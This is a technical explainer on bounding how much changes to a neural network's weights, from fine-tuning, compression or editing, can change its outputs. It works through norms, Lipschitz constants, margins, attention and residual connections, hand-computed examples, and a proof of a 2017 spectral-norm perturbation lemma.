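# Bounding how far a change in network weights can change a network's outputs

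## The question and the quantities it involves

A neural network uses a large set of numbers, its weights, to turn an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output. Training sets the weights, and developers often change them after a model is in use. They fine-tune the model on new examples, compress it by rounding its weights or setting some of them to zero, or edit it to correct a single fact. The weight update is the weights after such a change minus the weights before it, written Δθ for all the weights together and ΔW for the matrix of one layer.

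Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, describe the general assumption behind compression as the idea that small changes in a model's weights cause only small changes in its outputs. If this held for any small update, people who had tested a deployed model might not need to repeat all that work after updating it. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, describe how people similarly treat a compressed model as an equivalent replacement once its benchmark scores match the original's. But similar scores are not enough for some systems. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, points out that a service that stores old answers for reuse, or a regression test that compares two versions of a model, depends on exact agreement.

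The question first arose in hardware, around 1990. In *Sensitivity of feedforward neural networks to weight errors*, Stevenson, Winter and Widrow (1990) derived an approximate probability that an output neuron errs when the weights change by a given percentage, and found that this probability rises with the number of layers. Silicon prototypes were appearing at the time, and in *Quantitative Failure Models of Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Dzwonczyk (1991) set out to quantify the common conjecture that such networks are inherently fault-tolerant.

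### Layers, activations and logits

In its simplest form a network is a chain of layers, each of which computes

h_l = φ(W_l h_{l−1}).

Here h_0 is the input as a vector of numbers, W_l is the weight matrix of layer l, and φ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The vector h_l is the activation that layer l passes to the next layer. Language models add other components to this chain, but most of their weights are still in matrices that multiply activations.

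The last layer usually omits φ. Its outputs are the logits, one score for each possible class or, in a language model, each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The chosen answer is the one with the highest logit, and the margin is that logit minus the next highest. Evans and Tanner instead define the margin as the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, so it is negative when the model is wrong. The two definitions agree on correctly classified inputs.

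Suppose an update changes only one layer, which receives the activation h. Before φ acts, that layer's result moves by

(W + ΔW)h − Wh = ΔW h.

This product depends on h as well as on the update. If h is twice as long, the same update has twice the effect, and the layers above may then enlarge or shrink the resulting shift.

### Measuring the size of an update

Reasonable measures of a matrix's size can give different values for the same matrix, such as the update ΔW with rows (0.3, 0) and (0.4, 0.5).

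The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is the ordinary length of the matrix written as one long list of numbers. Here it is √(0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25) = √0.50, or about 0.707. The largest-entry norm is the largest absolute value of any entry, which is 0.5 here.

The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. The transpose of ΔW times ΔW has rows (0.25, 0.20) and (0.20, 0.25). The eigenvalues of this product are 0.45 and 0.05, and the spectral norm of ΔW is the square root of the larger, about 0.671. The activation (1, 1) is stretched by this maximum factor: it has length 1.414, and ΔW sends it to (0.3, 0.9), which has length 0.949. The activation (1, −1) is just as long, but ΔW sends it to (0.3, −0.1), which has length 0.316, so the same update produces a shift one third as large.

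The largest entry never exceeds the spectral norm, and the spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm. The three are close in a 2×2 matrix but can be far apart in a layer of realistic size, so a limit on "the size of the update" means little unless it specifies the norm. If every entry of a 4,096×4,096 update equals 0.001, the Frobenius and spectral norms are both about 4.1. If the entries have random signs instead, the Frobenius norm stays at 4.1 but the spectral norm drops to about 0.13, because the entries' contributions to any one output largely cancel.

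For updates that change several layers, Evans and Tanner combine all the weight changes into one vector and take its Euclidean norm. When only one layer changes, this is the Frobenius norm of ΔW.

### Lipschitz constants and Jacobians

A Lipschitz constant limits how far a function's output can move when its argument moves a given distance. By convention, the Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number K for which ‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≤ K‖a − b‖ for every a and b. For a linear layer, which sends h to Wh, K is the spectral norm of W (*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, 2023).

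That constant applies to changes in the layer's input, and a different one applies to changes in its weights. If h stays fixed and W varies, the layer's output changes by at most ‖h‖ times the Frobenius norm of ΔW, so the Lipschitz constant in the weights is ‖h‖, the length of the activation. With two or more layers, there may be no finite constant. The smallest example is a network with two weights and output w₂w₁x. Changing w₁ by δ changes the output by w₂xδ, and w₂ can be arbitrarily large. Theorems about weight changes therefore first restrict the weights to a bounded region, such as values between −1 and 1.

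The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its weights or to an earlier activation. It has one row for each output and one column for each quantity that varies. Multiplying the Jacobian at the original weights by the update gives the first-order estimate of the output change. In the two-weight network with w₁ = 2, w₂ = 3 and x = 1, the Jacobian with respect to (w₁, w₂) is (3, 2). If both weights grow by 0.1, the first-order estimate is 0.5. The true change is 2.1 × 3.1 − 6 = 0.51. The missing 0.01 is the product of the two weight changes, which a first-order estimate ignores.

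For a function with a single output, the Jacobian is the gradient, and the Lipschitz constant over a convex region is the length of the largest gradient there. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) extends this to ReLU networks, whose gradient is undefined at kinks, by taking the gradient within each linear piece. A Jacobian at one point is easy to use but describes the function only near that point, while a Lipschitz constant covers the whole region and is set by the point where the function is most sensitive.

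### What "the outputs change little" can mean

A network's "outputs" can mean its logits, the answer it chooses, or a long text it writes token by token. Felicio separates similar stages for compressed models: how far the predicted distribution moves, how many token choices change, and how those changes affect finished answers. A compressed model that stays close to the original at one stage may not stay close at the next.

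Suppose three tokens have logits 2.00, 1.99 and −1.00, so the margin between the top two is 0.01. An update that lowers the first logit by 0.01 and raises the second by 0.01 changes the answer, although it moves the logit vector by only 0.014. An update that raises all three logits by 5 moves the vector by 8.66, about 600 times as far, but changes neither the answer nor any probability, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. In general, the answer cannot change if every logit moves by less than half the margin. If some logit moves further, the answer may change, depending on which way the logits move.

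Experiments show the same dependence on the margin. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the small language model TinyLlama-1.1B on 100 grade-school mathematics problems in two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16, using greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest logit. The two formats produced different texts on 59 problems. The median margin at the steps measured on those problems was about 0.00001, and the margin was exactly zero in 30 cases. The median was 5.9 in matched cases where the texts agreed. The typical disturbance to a logit was about 0.026, far too small to change which token has the highest logit when the margin is 5.9.

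Long texts are more fragile than single answers because the model reads its own earlier tokens, so once one token differs, the two versions of the model have different inputs. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, observed this divergence without any weight update. They varied only the type and number of graphics processors and the number of prompts in a batch, which changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers and therefore the rounding. In one example, the token "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another, where the model chose "have" instead. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long chains of reasoning, the length of an answer to a competition mathematics problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens across twelve configurations. The standard deviation of its accuracy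 was 9 percentage points, though the test has only 30 problems, so this is about three answers. Since Δθ was zero throughout, no limit on Δθ can by itself guarantee identical long texts on ordinary hardware.

Outputs with different text can still give the same result. On a set of programming problems, Du and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct produced identical text in both formats only 26.2% of the time, yet the programs passed or failed the same tests 97.6% of the time. Results changed more often in mathematics, where 19% of the problems switched between a right and a wrong final answer with Qwen2.5-3B.

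### One input, the average, or every input

A claim about outputs must also specify which inputs it covers. A claim about one input can be quite precise, since the activations are then known numbers, but it may not hold for other inputs.

Most evaluations report averages over a data set, which can hide many changes to individual answers, including the loss of right answers that users relied on. Dutta and colleagues compared six ways of storing language models with fewer bits on seven benchmarks. Accuracy moved by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. The switches nearly cancelled, largely because models tend to have smaller margins where they are wrong, so wrong answers change more readily. With Llama2-70b under one 4-bit scheme, 5.0% of the right answers on a broad multiple-choice exam changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones, some of which became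 right.

An average can also be taken over random updates rather than inputs, which is the natural choice for hardware faults. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, compare two networks. One outputs the mean of n inputs, all equal to 1, and the other passes on a single input and ignores the rest. If each input fails with probability 0.001, both networks lose 0.001 of their output on average. With n = 1,000, the standard deviation of the loss is about 0.001 in the averaging network and 0.032 in the other, which loses its whole output once in a thousand times. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also prove that estimating the expected output error under random neuron failures, to within a constant factor, is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for all networks.

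Claims about every input need a proof, because there are too many possible images or prompts to test. Changing a linear layer's weights by ΔW shifts its output by ΔW x, so multiplying the input x by a thousand multiplies the shift by a thousand. A theorem must therefore either restrict the inputs to a bounded set or give a bound that grows with their size.

### A safe distance without a size

A network only multiplies, adds and applies φ, so if φ is continuous, the logits for a fixed input are a continuous function of the weights. If the margin at that input is positive, there is therefore some distance r > 0 such that no update shorter than r changes the answer for that input.

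But continuity gives no value for r. In the two-weight network with x = 1, keeping the output within 0.01 of its old value lets w₁ change by up to 0.01 if w₂ is 1, but by only 0.00001 if w₂ is 1,000, even though the network is continuous in both cases. The safe distance also varies between inputs. It is zero when the top two logits are tied, because the smallest change in either can determine which token is chosen. Such ties are possible because BF16 logits are rounded to steps of 0.0625 to 0.25. Felicio found them in 0.15% to 6.21% of greedy decoding steps, depending on the model and the text.

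Early hardware networks with threshold units had no guarantee of continuity, because a threshold unit's output jumps from −1 to +1 as its weighted sum crosses zero. Piché (1995), in *The selection of weight accuracies for Madalines*, found that threshold networks need more accurate weights than networks of smooth sigmoid units to achieve the same variance of output error.

A Lipschitz constant in the weights would supply the missing number, but the constants that have been proved are large. *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (2026) includes one for ReLU networks whose weights lie between −1 and 1 and whose inputs lie between 0 and 1. It bounds the change in output by the largest change in any weight, times the number of weight matrices, times the product of the layer widths, each increased by one. For 100 inputs, three hidden layers of 100 neurons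 and one output, the factor is 4 × 101⁴, or about 416 million. To guarantee that the output moves by less than 0.01, no weight may move by more than about 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹. This is about 2,500 times smaller than the spacing of 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1, so the guarantee permits no change that a computer could store in such a weight.

The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves a similar limit for more general choices of φ, again with a factor that grows exponentially with depth. Stronger conditions on the weights give a smaller factor. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) restates a known result that assumes a matrix norm of every layer is at most R, so that the factor depends on depth mainly through a power of R. With R = 1, inputs no larger than 1 and the same layer widths, the factor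 falls to about 160,000 and the permitted movement rises to 6 × 10⁻⁸. This movement is still tiny, and the R = 1 bound does not apply to a trained network whose layers have norms above 1.

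## A three-layer network worked by hand

The Lipschitz constants given so far are large partly because each holds for a whole region of weights and inputs. For one network and one input, a short calculation gives the exact effect of a weight update at each layer.

### The exact recursion

Let z_l = W_l h_{l−1} be the pre-activation of layer l, the vector that enters the nonlinear function, so that h_l = φ(z_l). After an update the layer has weights W_l + ΔW_l and receives the activation h_{l−1} + Δh_{l−1}. Multiplying these out and subtracting the old pre-activation leaves

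Δz_l = ΔW_l h_{l−1} + W_l Δh_{l−1} + ΔW_l Δh_{l−1}.

The first term is the effect of the new weights on the old input. The second is the effect of the fixed weights on the shifted input. The third is the interaction between the two changes, and it is zero unless both the layer's weights and its input have changed.

The nonlinear function then multiplies each entry of Δz_l by a slope:

Δh_l = s_l Δz_l, where s_l = (φ(z_l + Δz_l) − φ(z_l)) / Δz_l, entry by entry.

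This slope is the average of φ's derivative between the old and the new pre-activation. Where an entry of Δz_l is zero, the corresponding entry of Δh_l is zero too. The recursion is exact. It starts from Δh_0 = 0 because the update does not change the input. The last layer has no φ, so its slope is 1.

If the update leaves layer l alone, ΔW_l = 0 and the first and third terms vanish, but W_l Δh_{l−1} remains. The layer's output therefore still changes when an earlier layer has changed, unless W_l or φ cancels the shift. This is why, as *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) describes, how strongly a network responds to the weights of its first part depends on how strongly its second part responds to its own input.

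For very small shifts the recursion is simpler, because the interaction is negligible and the average slope is close to the derivative at the old pre-activation. Above the changed layers, a shift then passes from one layer to the next as δz_{l+1} = W_{l+1} D_l δz_l, where D_l is the diagonal matrix of those derivatives. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) writes the Jacobian of the last pre-activation with respect to the first as the product of all these matrices, each taken at the original weights.

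### Updates of equal size with different effects

Take a ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two units and one output:

- x = (1, 1)
- W₁ has rows (1, 0) and (1, −1.1)
- W₂ has rows (1, 0) and (0, 10)
- W₃ = (1, 10)

The first pre-activation is (1, −0.1). Its second entry is negative, so the second unit is off and h₁ = (1, 0). The second layer also outputs (1, 0), and the network's output is 1. The table shows three updates, each changing a single entry of W₁.

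| | Original | Top-left +0.2 | Bottom-right +0.2 | Bottom-right +0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | (1, −0.1) | (1.2, −0.1) | (1, 0.1) | (1, 0) |
| h₁ | (1, 0) | (1.2, 0) | (1, 0.1) | (1, 0) |
| h₂ | (1, 0) | (1.2, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Output | 1 | 1.2 | 11 | 1 |
| First-order estimate | – | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |

The two updates of 0.2 have the same Frobenius norm, spectral norm and largest entry, and both shift the first pre-activation by a distance of 0.2. But one moves the output by 0.2 and the other by 10.

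In the second case, the lower unit's pre-activation rises from −0.1 to 0.1 and its activation rises from 0 to 0.1, so the average slope is 0.5. The fixed weights of the next two layers each multiply the shift by 10, so the output changes by 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 × 10 = 10. If both weights were 1, the output would change by only 0.1.

The first-order estimate of this change is 0, because the lower unit is off at the original weights and so the derivative of the output with respect to the bottom-right weight is 0. Adding second or third derivatives would not help, since the output is constant until the weight has risen by 0.1. Beyond that point, the output grows by 100 for each unit of further increase in the weight. Using the derivative at the new weights is no more accurate, since that derivative is 100 and gives an estimate of 20 for the whole step.

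*Model-Dowser* (2026), a method for limiting what a model forgets in later training, ranks weights with an estimate of this kind. Changing one weight shifts only one pre-activation, by the weight change times the activation it multiplies. The method multiplies that shift by the length of the matching column of the Jacobian. The paper calls the estimate a conservative surrogate for ranking weights, not predicting the exact change in the output. But for this network and input, the top-left weight would score 1 and the bottom-right weight 0, which is the wrong order for a step of 0.2. Averaging the scores over many inputs would help if some of those inputs activate the lower unit.

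If only one layer of a ReLU network changes and no unit switches, the first-order estimate is exact. We can check this for a given input by comparing each pre-activation's distance from zero with the shift that reaches it. Here the shift, 0.2, was larger than the distance, 0.1. Linearised accounts of fine-tuning need this check because they treat the slopes as constant throughout training.

The interaction term appears when a second layer also changes. Suppose the bottom-right entry of W₂ rises from 10 to 11. This change alone has no effect because the entry multiplies an activation of 0. When the bottom-right entry of W₁ also rises by 0.2, the second layer's lower unit shifts by 10 × 0.1 from the original weight plus 1 × 0.1 from the interaction, and the output becomes 12. The W₁ update alone raises the output by 10, but the two updates together raise it by 11, so testing them one at a time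 would miss the interaction.

### Slopes of nonlinear functions

ReLU's derivative is 0 for a negative pre-activation and 1 for a positive one. Its average slope over a step lies strictly between 0 and 1 only when the pre-activation changes sign. ReLU can therefore shrink or remove a change in the pre-activation, but never enlarge it.

The same is true of tanh and the sigmoid. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) lists all three as 1-Lipschitz, meaning that their Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25. Both functions saturate, or flatten out, for large pre-activations, which damps small shifts. At a pre-activation of 3, the slope of tanh is about 0.0099, so it reduces a small shift about a hundredfold.

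This protection weakens if the shift is large enough to bring the unit out of saturation. Moving the pre-activation from 3 to 0 changes tanh by 0.995, an average slope of 0.33, which is about 34 times the slope at 3. The first-order estimate is again too low, but this time it is not zero.

GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU and common in language models, multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Its slope reaches about 1.129 at z = √2 and falls to about −0.129 at z = −√2, so a GELU unit can slightly enlarge a shift or reverse its sign. The excess over 1 matters little in one layer, but allowing for it in each of 48 layers makes a worst-case bound about 340 times larger.

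### Gates and normalisation layers

Many language models replace the single nonlinear function with a gated product such as SwiGLU. The layer computes two pre-activations, g and u, from the same input and outputs SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) is g times the sigmoid of g. The derivative with respect to g is proportional to u, and the derivative with respect to u is SiLU(g), so neither derivative is bounded over all activations.

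If g and u are both 1, raising each by 0.1 changes their product by 0.21. If both are 10, the same shifts change it by 2.01. Like the recursion, the exact change has three parts: the shift in g times the old u, the shift in u times the old g, and the product of the two shifts. An update that makes activations larger therefore also makes later gates more sensitive.

Normalisation layers rescale an activation to a standard size. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) gives the formulas for the two usual kinds. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the activation's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned offset. RMSNorm divides the activation by its length, then multiplies by γ and by the square root of the number of entries.

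The division makes the slope grow as the activation's spread or length shrinks. For example, in RMSNorm with γ = 1 and two entries, a shift of (−0.04, 0.03) changes the result by about 0.014 at the activation (3, 4) and by about 1.08, or 77 times as much, at (0.03, 0.04). The shift is perpendicular to the activation in both cases. A shift that only lengthens the activation doesn't change the result, since RMSNorm removes differences in length.

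For LayerNorm, the corresponding slope is γ divided by the standard deviation, except for shifts that the layer removes. If the standard deviation has no lower limit, there is no Lipschitz constant. Implementations usually add a small number to the variance before taking its square root. If that number is 0.00001 and γ is 1, the slope cannot exceed about 316, which is seldom useful in a bound. Newhouse and colleagues point out that an earlier transformer designed to have a Lipschitz bound may not have one in its official code, because the code sets this number to zero in one normalisation step.

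Normalisation also makes bounding easier, because its output has a maximum length that depends only on γ and the offset. The next layer's weight update therefore multiplies an activation of limited size, whatever the prompt.

### Attention

A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, combines information from different tokens through dot-product attention. Let x₁, …, x_n be the activations of n tokens. For token i, the layer computes a score x_iᵀAx_j with each token j, where A is the product of the learned query and key matrices, divided by a constant. Softmax turns these scores into attention probabilities. The layer then averages the token activations, weighted by these probabilities, and multiplies the result by a value matrix V.

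Softmax cannot enlarge a shift. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that softmax's Lipschitz constant is 1/2 for a whole family of ways to measure length, where earlier work often used 1. The values it measured on attention scores in GPT-2, Qwen3 and a vision transformer all stayed below 1/2. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) proves a bound that accounts for this. The absolute changes in the probabilities add up to at most half the difference between the largest and smallest score changes. With two equal scores, raising one by 0.1 moves the probabilities from 0.5 each to about 0.525 and 0.475. The absolute changes add up to 0.04996, against a limit of 0.05.

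The scores are hard to bound because they multiply activations by activations. Kim and colleagues proved that dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant. Their argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number and A = 1. If token i has the value 0, all its scores are 0 and its output is the plain average of the tokens. Moving that token slightly away from 0 shifts probability towards tokens on one side, which changes the output more when the tokens are more spread out. The derivative contains the variance of the token values, which has no upper limit.

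With tokens 0, R and −R, the derivative of the first output with respect to the first token is (2R² + 1)/3. This is 1 for R = 1, 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. The growth is nearly the same for a finite step. Moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 shifts its output by about 0.10 when R = 1, but by 5.8 when R = 10.

Restricting the inputs restores a constant. If no token activation is longer than R, Castin and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant is at most

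√3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n),

where ‖·‖ is the spectral norm. With ‖A‖ = ‖V‖ = 1 and 100 tokens, this is about 39 for R = 1 and about 3,470 for R = 10. For masked attention, in which each token can use only itself and earlier tokens, n + 1 replaces 4n + 1. Normalisation before the attention layer supplies the limit R in most transformers, so an update to the normalisation weights can change the constant as well.

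For a fixed R, the bound grows like the square root of the number of tokens. Castin and colleagues built inputs on which the sensitivity of BERT and GPT-2 layers grew at this rate. On ordinary text, sensitivity usually grew more slowly, close to the fourth root of the number of tokens. In pretrained GPT-2, however, it could grow faster than the square root, apparently because the tokens' activations also became larger in longer texts. A bound measured on short prompts may therefore be too low for long ones.

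These results concern shifts in the input to attention, the second term of the recursion. A change in A with the input held fixed is simpler to bound. Each score moves by at most ‖ΔA‖R², so the largest and smallest score changes differ by at most 2‖ΔA‖R². By the result in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, the probabilities then move by at most ‖ΔA‖R² in total, and the output of the head by at most ‖V‖ ‖ΔA‖ R³. The output also cannot move by more than 2‖V‖R, because the old and new outputs are both averages of the same vectors.

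The actual effect may be much smaller, depending on how the probabilities are distributed. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.5, the softmax Jacobian has a spectral norm of 0.5. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the norm is about 0.02. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) notes that changes to query and key weights pass through this Jacobian, which can weaken them before they reach the rest of the network. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) uses the norm's dependence on the probabilities to derive a tighter local Lipschitz bound for attention than earlier ones. Such a bound is valid only near the activations where it was computed. A larger update can make the probabilities less concentrated on one token, much as it can bring a tanh unit out of saturation.

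*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, still describes standard attention as locally but not globally Lipschitz. Kim and colleagues proposed a variant that scores tokens by the distance between them and uses the same matrix for queries and keys. This variant has a global Lipschitz constant for any fixed number of tokens, but the bound does not apply to existing models because the architecture is different.

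### Residual connections

Transformers do not pass an activation only through the components above. A residual connection adds each component's output to its input, h_l = h_{l−1} + F_l(h_{l−1}). The running sum is the residual stream. A shift that enters the stream therefore continues unchanged and also passes through F_l:

Δh_l = Δh_{l−1} + ΔF_l.

Suppose the update does not change F_l, which has a Lipschitz constant of 0.1. Without the residual connection, the layer would shrink every shift at least tenfold. With it, the shift after the layer is between 0.9 and 1.1 times as long as before. Over 48 such layers, the shift could end up anywhere from about 0.006 to 97 times its original length. Residual connections keep a shift from vanishing rapidly in layers with small Lipschitz constants, but they do not ensure that it stays the same size.

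*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* describes how a weight update enters the residual stream. If W is a matrix that writes to the stream and a is its input activation, changing W by ΔW adds ΔW a to the stream. To first order, the Jacobians of the later layers turn this shift into a change in the logits, unless they map it to zero. This is why updates to very different components can have similar effects on the output.

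The effect of a weight error also depends on how large a block's output is relative to the stream it is added to. *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (2026) analyses errors proportional to a layer's weights, such as those from rounding. If a block's output is p times as large as the stream, the relative error it introduces there is proportional to p/√(1 + p²), which is about 0.1 when p = 0.1 and 0.71 when p = 1. The derivation then assumes that a relative shift of a given size in the stream has the same effect on the logits whichever block introduced it. This assumption needs testing in a given model, because two shifts of equal size in the same layer of the worked example had effects that differed by a factor of 50.

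Newhouse and colleagues tried to give a whole transformer a finite Lipschitz constant by limiting its weight matrices throughout training. They also modified attention and the residual connections, and removed layer normalisation. Their 145-million-parameter model reached 21.2% accuracy on internet text with a Lipschitz bound below 10, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary baseline. Matching the baseline's accuracy raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴. Yet on a batch of 393,000 tokens, that model's largest activation entry was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. The bound was computed by multiplying and adding the worst cases of all the components, and it had no practical relation to the activations that occurred.

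### A layer-by-layer bound on the margin

For simple networks, one can bound the recursion directly using the actual fixed weights. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) does this for chains of layers whose nonlinear function is non-negative, non-decreasing and 1-Lipschitz, as ReLU is. The result concerns the difference between the logits of two classes i and j, which is the margin when i is the chosen class and j the runner-up.

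Suppose no entry of the matrix in layer N moves by more than ε, and all other layers stay fixed. The derivation has three steps:

1. Each entry of layer N's pre-activation moves by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values in h_{N−1}. The nonlinear function cannot enlarge this.
2. In each later hidden layer, the largest shift of any entry grows by at most the largest row sum of absolute weights.
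3. At the last layer, the difference between the two logits moves by at most that shift times the sum over k of |W_ik − W_jk|, where W_ik and W_jk are the last layer's weights for the two classes.

The change in the difference is at most the product of these factors. If the update is in the last layer, the bound is 2ε times the sum of the entries of that layer's input, because the two rows may move in opposite directions.

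To apply this to the worked example, we add a second class whose logit is always 0, so the margin equals the original output. The absolute values of the input's entries sum to 2, the largest row sum in W₂ is 10, and the weights in W₃ sum to 11. The margin can therefore change by at most 2 × 10 × 11 × ε = 220ε, which is 44 for ε = 0.2.

The true maximum is 30.4, reached by raising every entry of W₁ by 0.2. The bound is larger partly because it uses only the largest row sum of W₂. Treating the two units separately limits their shifts after the second layer to 0.4 and 4, which lowers the bound to 0.4 + 10 × 4 = 40.4. The remaining gap of 10 arises because the lower unit starts at −0.1 and must first rise to zero, while the bound counts its full shift as if the unit were already on.

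The bound is much looser as a test of whether the chosen class can change. It guarantees that the class stays the same only for ε below 1/220, about 0.0045. But the lower unit can only add to this output, and the upper unit's contribution stays positive until ε reaches 0.5, so the class cannot change before then. The guaranteed distance is about 110 times too short because absolute values discard the direction in which each unit can move the margin.

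A loose bound may still be useful during training. Tsai and colleagues trained a four-layer network on handwritten digits, adding their bound and a penalty on the weight matrices' norms to the training objective. They searched for harmful weight changes by repeatedly stepping in the direction that increased the loss. Over the perturbation sizes they tested, the area under the curve of accuracy against size was about twice as large for the best network trained this way as for the standard network. When the weights were rounded to 2 bits, its accuracy also fell about a third as much as the standard network's. The experiments used only one kind of search, so they don't rule out more harmful weight changes.

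Tsai and colleagues' extension to several changed layers adds one term for each layer, but its published general definition uses column sums of the later weights where it should use row sums, as the proofs do. The interaction terms also require the largest activation that the changed earlier layers could produce. To find it, Tsai and colleagues raise every weight after the first layer by ε and shift each first-layer weight by ε in the direction that increases its unit's pre-activation. This gives the largest activation in the first layer, but may not in later layers if some weights are negative.

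Let the input be 1, let the first layer have weights 1 and 2, let the second layer have a single unit with weights −10 and 6, and let both rows of the last layer be 0. With ε = 0.1, the recipe gives the second layer an activation of 1.92, and so a bound of 0.384 on the change in margin. Lowering the first weight to 0.9 instead of raising it, with the other increases as before, makes the activation 3.9. Changing the last layer's two weights to 0.1 and −0.1 then moves the margin by 0.78, about twice that bound. For ReLU networks, the bound is valid if the activations are computed with each input replaced by its absolute value and each weight by its absolute value plus ε. In this example, the valid bound is 4.78, about six times the 0.78 change.

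## The 2017 spectral-norm bound

Tsai and colleagues measured an update by its largest entry. An earlier bound needs only two numbers per layer, the spectral norms of the weights and of the update, and allows every layer to change at once. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro proved it in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017), as a lemma for a theorem about errors on new data. Researchers were still using the bound in 2026.

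### The lemma

The lemma covers a chain of d layers with ReLU after every layer except the last. Let ‖·‖ stand for the length of a vector and for the spectral norm of a matrix. There are two conditions:

- The input x is no longer than B.
- In every layer l, ‖ΔW_l‖ is at most ‖W_l‖/d.

The output then moves by at most

e · B · (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖ ⋯ ‖W_d‖) · (‖ΔW₁‖/‖W₁‖ + ⋯ + ‖ΔW_d‖/‖W_d‖),

where e is about 2.718. Each fraction in the sum is the relative change of one layer. With three layers of spectral norm 1, inputs of length 1 and a relative change of 1% in each layer, the output moves by at most 0.03e, or about 0.082.

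The bound holds for every input of length up to B and every update that meets the condition. The chosen answer also stays the same if its margin is more than √2 times the bound, because the difference between two logits changes by at most √2 times the distance the logit vector moves.

The lemma applies to networks without biases, the constants that most networks add to each pre-activation. The usual way to include biases, described in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (Yi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), is to append an entry fixed at 1 to each activation vector and treat the biases as the weights on that entry. Each hidden layer's weight matrix must then pass the 1 on to the next layer, so its spectral norm is at least 1.

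### The proof

The proof starts from the exact recursion for the worked network and replaces each term with its largest possible length. Let D_l be the length of the shift in layer l's pre-activation, P_l the product of the first l spectral norms, and r_l the relative change of layer l. The claim is that, for every layer,

D_l ≤ (1 + 1/d)^l · P_l · B · (r₁ + ⋯ + r_l).

At layer 0 both sides are zero, because the update does not change the input. Suppose the claim holds for layer l. It follows for layer l + 1 in five steps:

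1. The recursion gives Δz_{l+1} = (W_{l+1} + ΔW_{l+1}) Δh_l + ΔW_{l+1} h_l. By the definition of the spectral norm, D_{l+1} is at most (‖W_{l+1}‖ + ‖ΔW_{l+1}‖) ‖Δh_l‖ + ‖ΔW_{l+1}‖ ‖h_l‖.
2. ReLU never enlarges a shift, so ‖Δh_l‖ is at most D_l.
3. ReLU also sends zero to zero, so it never lengthens an activation. Since the input is no longer than B, ‖h_l‖ is at most P_l B.
4. The condition on the update's size gives ‖W_{l+1}‖ + ‖ΔW_{l+1}‖ ≤ (1 + 1/d) ‖W_{l+1}‖. Therefore D_{l+1} ≤ (1 + 1/d) ‖W_{l+1}‖ D_l + r_{l+1} P_{l+1} B.
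5. Inserting the claim for D_l turns the first term into (1 + 1/d)^{l+1} P_{l+1} B (r₁ + ⋯ + r_l). Multiplying the second term by (1 + 1/d)^{l+1} can only enlarge it, and the two terms then add up to the claim for layer l + 1.

At the last layer, the extra factor is (1 + 1/d)^d. Since 1 + t never exceeds e^t, this factor is at most e at any depth. It is 2.37 for three layers and 2.68 for 32 layers.

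The factor e therefore allows for interactions between changed layers, and the condition on the update's size keeps these interactions small. Without that condition, the formula can fail. For example, in a network with two layers of one unit each, weights of 1 and an input of 1, raising both weights to 5 raises the output from 1 to 25. This is a change of 24, but the formula gives a bound of only e × 8, or about 21.7.

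A small change to the argument removes the condition. If we keep the actual norms in step 4, the same induction shows that the output moves by at most

B · [(‖W₁‖ + ‖ΔW₁‖) ⋯ (‖W_d‖ + ‖ΔW_d‖) − ‖W₁‖ ⋯ ‖W_d‖],

for updates of any size. This direct product bound gives exactly 24 in the two-unit example. It also implies the lemma with e − 1, about 1.72, in place of e. No smaller constant works for all depths, because a long chain of single units with positive weights comes arbitrarily close to it when every weight grows by 1/d.

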